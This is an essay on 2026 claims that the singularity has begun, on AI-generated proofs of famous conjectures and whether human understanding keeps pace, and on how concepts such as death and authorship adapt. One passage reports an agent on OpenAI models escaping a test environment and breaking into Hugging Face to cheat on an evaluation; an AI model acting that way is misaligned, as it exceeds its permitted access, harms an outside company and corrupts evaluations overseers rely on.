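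Five forecasts are too few to support a percentage, especially when they were chosen because they drew attention. The ledger and Todd differ mainly in how they treat a forecast that comes true late. AI now writes most of the code at several leading companies, so Amodei was much nearer the truth than someone who expected no such change for ten years, but the ledger's rule counts his forecast as a miss. The size of the error matters more for deciding whom to believe next time, though deadlines matter to someone who has to pass a law by a certain date.

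Accurate forecasts over a year or two are also weak evidence that longer-term forecasts will be accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups could agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores would lead to an intelligence explosion.

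Forecasters keep revising their long-range dates in response to news. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. It is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but a date that can move by a year and a half in a single quarter is a weak basis for planning.

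### The announcements of 2026

In 2026 several technology leaders went further than forecasting and declared that the singularity had begun, or nearly so.

| Speaker | Apparent meaning | Evidence offered | Commercial interest | Closest school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, January and July | Undefined | Recent AI advances | Owns a large stake in the AI developer xAI | Unclear |
| Sam Altman, July | A gradual transformation, already under way | How far AI had come in a decade | Runs OpenAI | Accelerating change |
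| Patrick and John Collison, August | A major turn in long-term trends | A surge in new businesses | Their company, Stripe, serves AI firms | Accelerating change |
| Jack Clark, October | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up | AI's results in science and programming | Co-founded Anthropic, which planned to sell shares | Intelligence explosion |
| Demis Hassabis | An early stage | None in the remark itself | Chairs Google DeepMind | Accelerating change |

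Altman told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took this to mean that AI could now improve itself, which would fit the intelligence-explosion school. But a year earlier, in the essay "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), Altman had described a gradual change that people would come to find routine, and had written that humanity was already past the "event horizon".

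His remark came days after an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. Musk's July statement, "We are in the Singularity", was a reply to a post that mentioned the incident. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, who argued that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson is right about the incident, but his test is new, and Good's intelligence explosion could happen with machines that did exactly what their owners asked.

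The Collisons offered the most measurable evidence. In a letter to investors, they dated the start of the singularity to 1 January. Kahn reports that the number of companies incorporating through Stripe more than doubled, new sign-ups rose by 50% in a year, and the typical new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's customers had at the same stage. Some of this could reflect Stripe winning more business, but an analysis of American census data also found a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025, with little change in larger ones.

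That is a notable shift in how people start companies, but calling it the singularity makes the word mean very little. Stripe conceded in the letter that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". The announcement was also useful to the company. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) reports that Stripe argued such a moment was a good reason to stay private. It was also buying OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models, for more than $8 billion. *Stripe 拒絕 IPO 策略* (林, 2026) reports that the news site The Decoder suggested the singularity was partly an excuse for avoiding the scrutiny that public companies face.

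Clark made the fullest case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting, which he published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as AI driving science so fast that people find it hard to keep up. His evidence included AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems, trials of drugs largely designed by AI, and AI systems operating laboratory equipment. He added that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

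These examples show that AI can now do research, which is a necessary step towards what Clark describes. They don't measure the speed of science as a whole, and he expected most of that acceleration in the coming years. He also acknowledged that he both describes AI's progress and is partly responsible for it. He named his lecture, "Inside the Event Horizon", after Vinge's school, but in it he asked economists to prepare for what was coming. As Bostrom had pointed out to Vinge, preparing makes sense only if people can foresee something past the horizon.

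Hassabis was the most cautious. He said humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity", which could mean the singularity is a few months or a century away.

### Why nobody can score the announcements

The three schools would disagree about whether the singularity had begun in a given year. For the accelerating-change school, the start date is a matter of choice because an exponential curve has no natural starting point. Kurzweil still chooses 2045. The intelligence-explosion school needs evidence that each improvement in AI produces a larger or faster one. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is consistent with that, but also with a single jump. Vinge's school would say the singularity had begun only if greater-than-human minds were shaping events in ways people could not foresee. The forecasting errors of the past 18 months have simpler causes.

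Musk, Altman and Clark could therefore all be right on one definition and wrong on another, and no future event would force any of them to admit a mistake. The question Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2016 suggests a stricter standard, which is that progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. If METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is correct, AI development at one company has made one of the roughly three doublings needed to reach that standard, and science as a whole has much further to go. Clark could turn his announcement into a forecast by choosing a measure of scientific progress and saying how much faster it will be rising in 2030.

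## Whether human understanding is keeping pace

Benjamin Todd's scores show that most forecasters have recently underestimated AI. But people can understand a result that surprised them, so the scores don't measure understanding. The clearest evidence about understanding comes from mathematics, where a computer can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. In most other subjects, if experts can't follow an AI's reasoning, it may simply be wrong.

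### What a proof checker establishes

Mathematicians write proofs for one another and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, explains that a formal proof includes every step, each basic enough for a computer to check. Lean is a programming language for writing and checking formal proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions that the writer entered.

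The definitions could still be wrong. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined a prime as any odd number, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because every even number is 1 plus another odd number. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that he worries more about this kind of mistake than about bugs in Lean. People therefore have to read the theorem's statement and definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

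Lean has made a practical difference. In October 2026, the day after releasing its 722 mathematical papers, OpenAI withdrew three and corrected 14 because of sign errors, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Only about a third of the results came with formal proofs. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that by late November several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retraction, but none with a certificate had. He adds that Lean has had bugs too, some of which once allowed proofs that 0 = 1.

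Checking a proof, whether by computer or by hand, doesn't explain why the theorem is true. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 checking every step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. When he began to present it, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow had none. He says he really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

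A Lean proof is a kind of program, so understanding a proof can be compared to understanding software. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) draws on his 1980s recordings of programmers thinking aloud as they worked on existing code. A programmer can run a program and see that it works without knowing what half of it is for, but needs to know what each part does to change it safely. Similarly, mathematicians need to know why a proof works before they can use its ideas on another problem.

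### Three proofs and their readers

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns problems that computers can solve only approximately. One such problem is dividing people into two groups so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are separated. The best standard method always separates at least about 88% as many pairs as the ideal division would. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even a slightly higher percentage is as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

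OpenAI released its model's proof on 6 October. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, began reading that night and sent her impressions to her husband, Aaronson. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her complaint that the paper was so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked OpenAI's Astra model for two of the central claims, it had to assemble them from all over the paper. The main construction was a new way of encoding information that resembled neither of the standard ones, and she called it "some alien craziness".

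Moshkovitz had met two difficulties, bad writing and an unfamiliar idea. Bad writing is easy to fix, and Gasarch reports that Fortnow soon got a clearer version of the paper by asking Anthropic's Claude for one. An unfamiliar idea takes longer because the reader has to learn it, but Moshkovitz did not think this one was beyond her. She wrote that there was a lot to learn "from the aliens" and suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

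The rush has also affected human writing. Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had proved a weaker result related to the conjecture after seven years of work in the area. On 11 September, Minzer heard that OpenAI might soon announce something stronger. Three days later, Huxiu reports, the team posted 95 pages and wrote on the first page that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not what they wanted.

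The second proof concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into one number. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The minus signs in the determinant make shortcuts possible. A 20-by-20 determinant has more than two quintillion terms when written out, but a computer can find it with a few thousand multiplications. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a claim that specialists write as VP ≠ VNP.

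Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's proof shows that for an n-by-n grid, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to some multiple of (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

Fortnow published an outline of the method the next day, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof splits the problem into two cases. One uses rank, the number of independent rows in a grid. The other uses diagonalisation, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Mathematicians have used diagonalisation since the nineteenth century, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, called it "the oldest trick in the book". He also said he understood little of the proofs so far. The outline shows that experts could recognise the main ideas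 within a day, though that is much less than full understanding.

The Riemann hypothesis, that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as chance would allow, has been the hardest to follow. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a smooth formula gives about 78,627. The hypothesis implies that for all larger numbers too, the error never grows much beyond the number's square root, which for one million is 1,000.

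On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17.4 million lines of Lean with no ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge had also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. At 50 pages a day, it would take nearly 14 years to read.

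Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the proof's ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. They have started trying to understand it. On 1 December, hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

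### Late or shut out

Enough work will let people understand these proofs if they are only behind, but not if the proofs are beyond human ability. The autumn's other results give some idea of how fast that work goes.

OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists had worked through the proof within two weeks, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it needed no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In late October, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logical puzzles. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow recommends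 starting with Ryan O'Donnell's.

| Result | Date | Early progress in understanding it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis | 6 October | Number theorists had unpacked the proof by 19 October |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 6 October | Claude had written a clearer version by 18 October |
| Exponential-time hypothesis is false | 25 October | Two researchers had posted simpler proofs by 28 October |
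| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Mathematicians had confirmed every step by computer by 21 November |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | Fortnow outlined the method on 24 November |

So far, human understanding seems to be merely delayed. But these results are among the most famous, so they attract the best readers, and the proof that people worked through most thoroughly relied on ideas they already knew. The Riemann proof is a harder test, but it is only two weeks old.

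The Riemann proof could contain a few ideas that people can grasp, even though it is 17.4 million lines long. Formal proofs are long partly because they spell out background that an expert takes for granted. When Anthropic translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in September, it took 13 million lines, but number theorists have understood that proof since the 1990s.

People might be unable to follow a proof because of its length, even if they understood every concept in it. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Twenty years later, other mathematicians had reduced the number to 633, which was still too many to check by hand. Mathematicians could follow the strategy, but nobody had found a short reason why all the cases worked out. Some theorems may have no short proof.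 David Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything explicable doesn't address this problem, because it assumes unlimited time.

Mathematicians were already relying on proofs they hadn't fully understood. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow admits that he gave up on several celebrated proofs and trusted the authors and other readers. No single person had ever fully understood the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that when the company Axiom Math formalised the proof this autumn, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Someone had understood each part of that proof well enough to write it, but a proof written by an AI may contain parts that no person has ever understood.

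Even if people could understand every proof, they might fall further behind. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a dinner on 24 November where Aaronson and his guests were still trying to make sense of VP ≠ VNP. Before dessert, OpenAI released another major result, this one on the fastest possible way to multiply grids of numbers.

If specialists could digest 30 major results a month, the 372 open problems solved by OpenAI's October release would take them about a year. If a similar release came every three months, they would end that year with more than 1,100 results left to digest, or over three years of work. These rates are invented, but they show how people could fall so far behind that, in practice, they never reach most results.

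AI can also help people read faster. Fortnow suggests that readers who are stuck on a step ask AI for help, where they once had to write to the author. But it is much clearer that AI is speeding up the checking of proofs than that it is speeding up understanding. Translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean took a team of AI agents 11 days in September, and by November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. Nobody has measured a similar improvement in how fast a mathematician learns a new idea.

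### A conference tests its authors

STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has begun to require authors to demonstrate understanding. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The organisers worried about talks in which the authors could not answer basic questions.

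For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers. The papers are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but they have to disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author, not an AI, explains the main ideas. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

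STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600. The public list STOC posted in November has 1,665. If every paper gets three reviews, each of the 99 committee members is responsible for about 50 reviews, compared with about 24 if there were 800 papers. Members can pass reviews to outside experts, but most of those experts are submitting papers too.

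The increase gives readers more papers to read, and the number of readers has not doubled. It doesn't show that authors understand less, because AI also helps people who know their subject finish papers sooner. The videos may catch people who can't explain their own work, but a good talk shows only that one author understands the paper. Everyone else still has to learn it.

### How ventilators changed the meaning of death

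Mathematicians knew what the Riemann hypothesis meant long before AI proved it, but David Roden and Zoltán Boldizsár Simon were concerned with cases in which concepts themselves stop working. This has happened before on a smaller scale, when a new technology created cases where an existing concept failed to apply or applied in conflicting ways. Philosophers of technology call this conceptual disruption.

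Jeroen Hopster, Guido Löhr and colleagues, philosophers who study the ethics of technology, distinguished three forms of conceptual disruption in work published in 2023. In a gap, people have no concept for the new thing. In an overlap, two concepts with different implications both seem to fit. In the third form, a concept still applies but no longer serves the values people rely on it to protect. A standard example in this field is the effect of the mechanical ventilator on the concept of death.

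Before ventilators, a person whose brain stopped working also stopped breathing, and the heart stopped within minutes. Whichever failed first, the other two soon followed, so doctors rarely had to decide which failure was death. During a polio epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952, medical students kept patients alive by squeezing air into their lungs by hand, sometimes for weeks. Machines took over this work as intensive care spread in the 1950s. Hospitals then had some patients whose brains had been destroyed but whose hearts still beat.

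In 1959, the French doctors Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 such patients and called their condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. These patients were alive by the old test of heartbeat, but they would never wake or breathe unaided. Switching off the ventilator might be killing them if they were alive, but if they were dead, families were waiting for nothing and surgeons could use their organs. The first human heart transplant, in December 1967, made it urgent to decide which they were.

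A Harvard committee proposed in 1968 that doctors should treat permanent loss of brain function as death, and listed tests for it. In 1981, an American presidential commission recommended a model law that defined death as either the irreversible end of circulation and breathing or the irreversible end of all functions of the entire brain. Most American states adopted it or something similar. Revising the concept of death took 16 years from the Copenhagen epidemic to the Harvard report, and another 13 to reach the model law.

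Some disputes about brain death remain. British doctors test for the permanent loss of brainstem function, while American law refers to the whole brain. Some patients who pass the American tests for brain death still have a working hypothalamus, which regulates hormones. Doctors declare them dead even though their condition doesn't quite fit the law's wording. New Jersey lets families refuse the brain standard on religious grounds. In 2013, California doctors declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead, but her family moved her to New Jersey, where a ventilator supported her body until 2018. An American committee paused its attempt to revise the model law in 2023 because its members could not agree.

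The redefinition of death is encouraging evidence that human concepts can adapt. People noticed the problem, described it and agreed on a rule that works in nearly all cases, even though philosophers never settled what death is. The old concept also survived, since most people still die when their heart and breathing stop. But the change took a generation, and it involved only one concept, during a period when few others were changing as quickly.

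### Who is the author?

AI is now putting a similar strain on the concept of authorship. An author used to be the person who had the ideas, wrote them down, understood them and answered for the mistakes. One person or a small team usually filled all these roles, so people seldom had to say which role made someone an author.

The people who understand a paper and answer for it may now not be the source of its main ideas. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues posted a new method for a classic problem, finding the shortest network that connects a set of points. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI". The researchers checked the method carefully and then simplified the explanation. They are clearly the authors if authorship means understanding a paper and answering for it, but not if it means having had the main ideas. In the terms of Hopster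 and colleagues, this is closest to an overlap, because two parts of the old concept lead to different answers.

Editors reached a rule much faster than doctors did. Several papers listed ChatGPT as an author soon after its release in November 2022. The journal *Nature* ruled this out in January 2023, and a committee of medical editors did the same that May, on the grounds that a chatbot cannot take responsibility for a paper. The medical editors already had a principle to apply, since they had required authors to be accountable since 2013. STOC's *Call for Papers* likewise requires all listed authors to be human and responsible for the submission.

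This settles who is responsible for a paper, but not who deserves credit for it. Universities use papers to decide whom to hire, and Fortnow (2026) asks in *How Will We Judge?* whether they will end up rewarding good prompting and access to expensive models. He expects that once statements about AI use affect careers, people will write them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. A group of theory faculty has suggested that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and test how well the candidate understands them. Like STOC, they would give more weight to understanding the result and less to producing it.

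Departments can adopt that rule without deciding what authorship is, just as hospitals adopted the brain standard without a theory of death. But authorship is an easy case, because a journal can set a rule for its own pages and few people outside research will object. Deciding whether an AI can suffer, or whether a copied mind is the same person, would involve far more people and higher stakes.

### Revising concepts deliberately

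Philosophers call the deliberate improvement of concepts conceptual engineering. People could try it before a crisis, for example by agreeing now on what evidence would show that an AI deserves moral consideration. The Harvard committee had to define death while patients were on ventilators and surgeons were waiting for organs, so critics suspected that it had chosen its definition for the surgeons' convenience. An earlier discussion would have avoided some of that suspicion.

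The philosopher Herman Cappelen has argued that nobody has much control over what words mean, so a committee's improved definition may change nothing. This is a serious problem for ordinary speech but a smaller one for law and professional rules, where lawmakers and professional bodies can define a word for their own purposes.

Speed is harder to deal with. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At ten times the speed, the 16 years between Copenhagen and the Harvard report would become about 19 months. A committee might be able to revise one concept in that time, but probably not ten at once. It would also have to guess which concepts were about to fail, and hardly anyone in 1940 would have expected the concept of death to be one of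 them.

### Using AI to reason better

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technological progress to speed up much more than human decision-making, so they recommend developing AI that helps people reason, forecast and reach agreements early enough to use it on the hardest decisions. They think some problems can't wait for this help, because some dangers may arrive and some choices may be settled before it is available.

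AI can already help people understand mathematics papers. Moshkovitz used it to find the claims buried in a bad paper, and Fortnow got a clearer paper by asking AI for one. AI could also help people understand a long treaty or a dispute about digital minds by finding the main disagreement and explaining each side's reasons.

One objection is that people would depend on AI to tell them whether to trust AI. A mathematician who doubts Claude's explanation of a proof can go back to the Lean version, which a much simpler program has checked, but a minister who asks an AI to explain a proposed law on digital minds has no such program. The explanation might be clear and persuasive but wrong, and the minister would feel just as well informed. Several independent systems could check one another, but they might make the same mistakes if developers trained them on similar data.

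People can at least test whether an explanation has taught them anything. STOC's videos do this in a simple way, and an official could do it by answering questions about a policy without the AI's help. Such a test would expose someone who had only repeated an explanation, but not someone who had thoroughly learned a false one.

### Slowing down

The remaining option is to slow AI down until people can follow it. Sam Altman proposed something like this in a podcast released on 6 December 2026. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman wants governments to limit how far AI can surpass human intelligence, so that people "can still understand" what is happening and predict reasonably well what comes next. As a self-described natural accelerationist, Altman found this conclusion hard to accept. But he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement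 would go well for people, and he thought that things people can't understand may be harder to control.

In the same conversation, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". In July he had said it was already in it.

A slowdown would delay the benefits Altman expects from AI, such as an end to the common cold and faster progress in medicine. It would also need agreement among competitors, and a country that ignored the limit could gain a large advantage. Support for a common limit from the head of one leading company is useful, though a limit might also protect the companies already ahead.

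Even if everyone agreed to limit AI, intelligence may be the wrong thing to limit. No accepted scale compares an AI's intelligence with a person's. The systems that proved VP ≠ VNP succeeded where people had failed for more than forty years, yet Fortnow could outline the method in a day. A less capable system that produced thousands of ordinary results a week might leave people further behind.

Altman doesn't expect the limit to be permanent, because he thinks "people will get smarter". Embryo selection and brain implants are unlikely to help soon. Better tools and education might, but if the limit rises only as fast as people's own abilities, it could stay low for decades.

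Governments could instead require understanding directly. Before releasing a new model, for example, a company might have to show that its staff can explain, without the model's help, why they believe it is safe. This would allow faster progress wherever people were keeping up. But it would be difficult to decide what counts as an adequate explanation, and a company losing money every week has a strong incentive to argue for a lenient standard.
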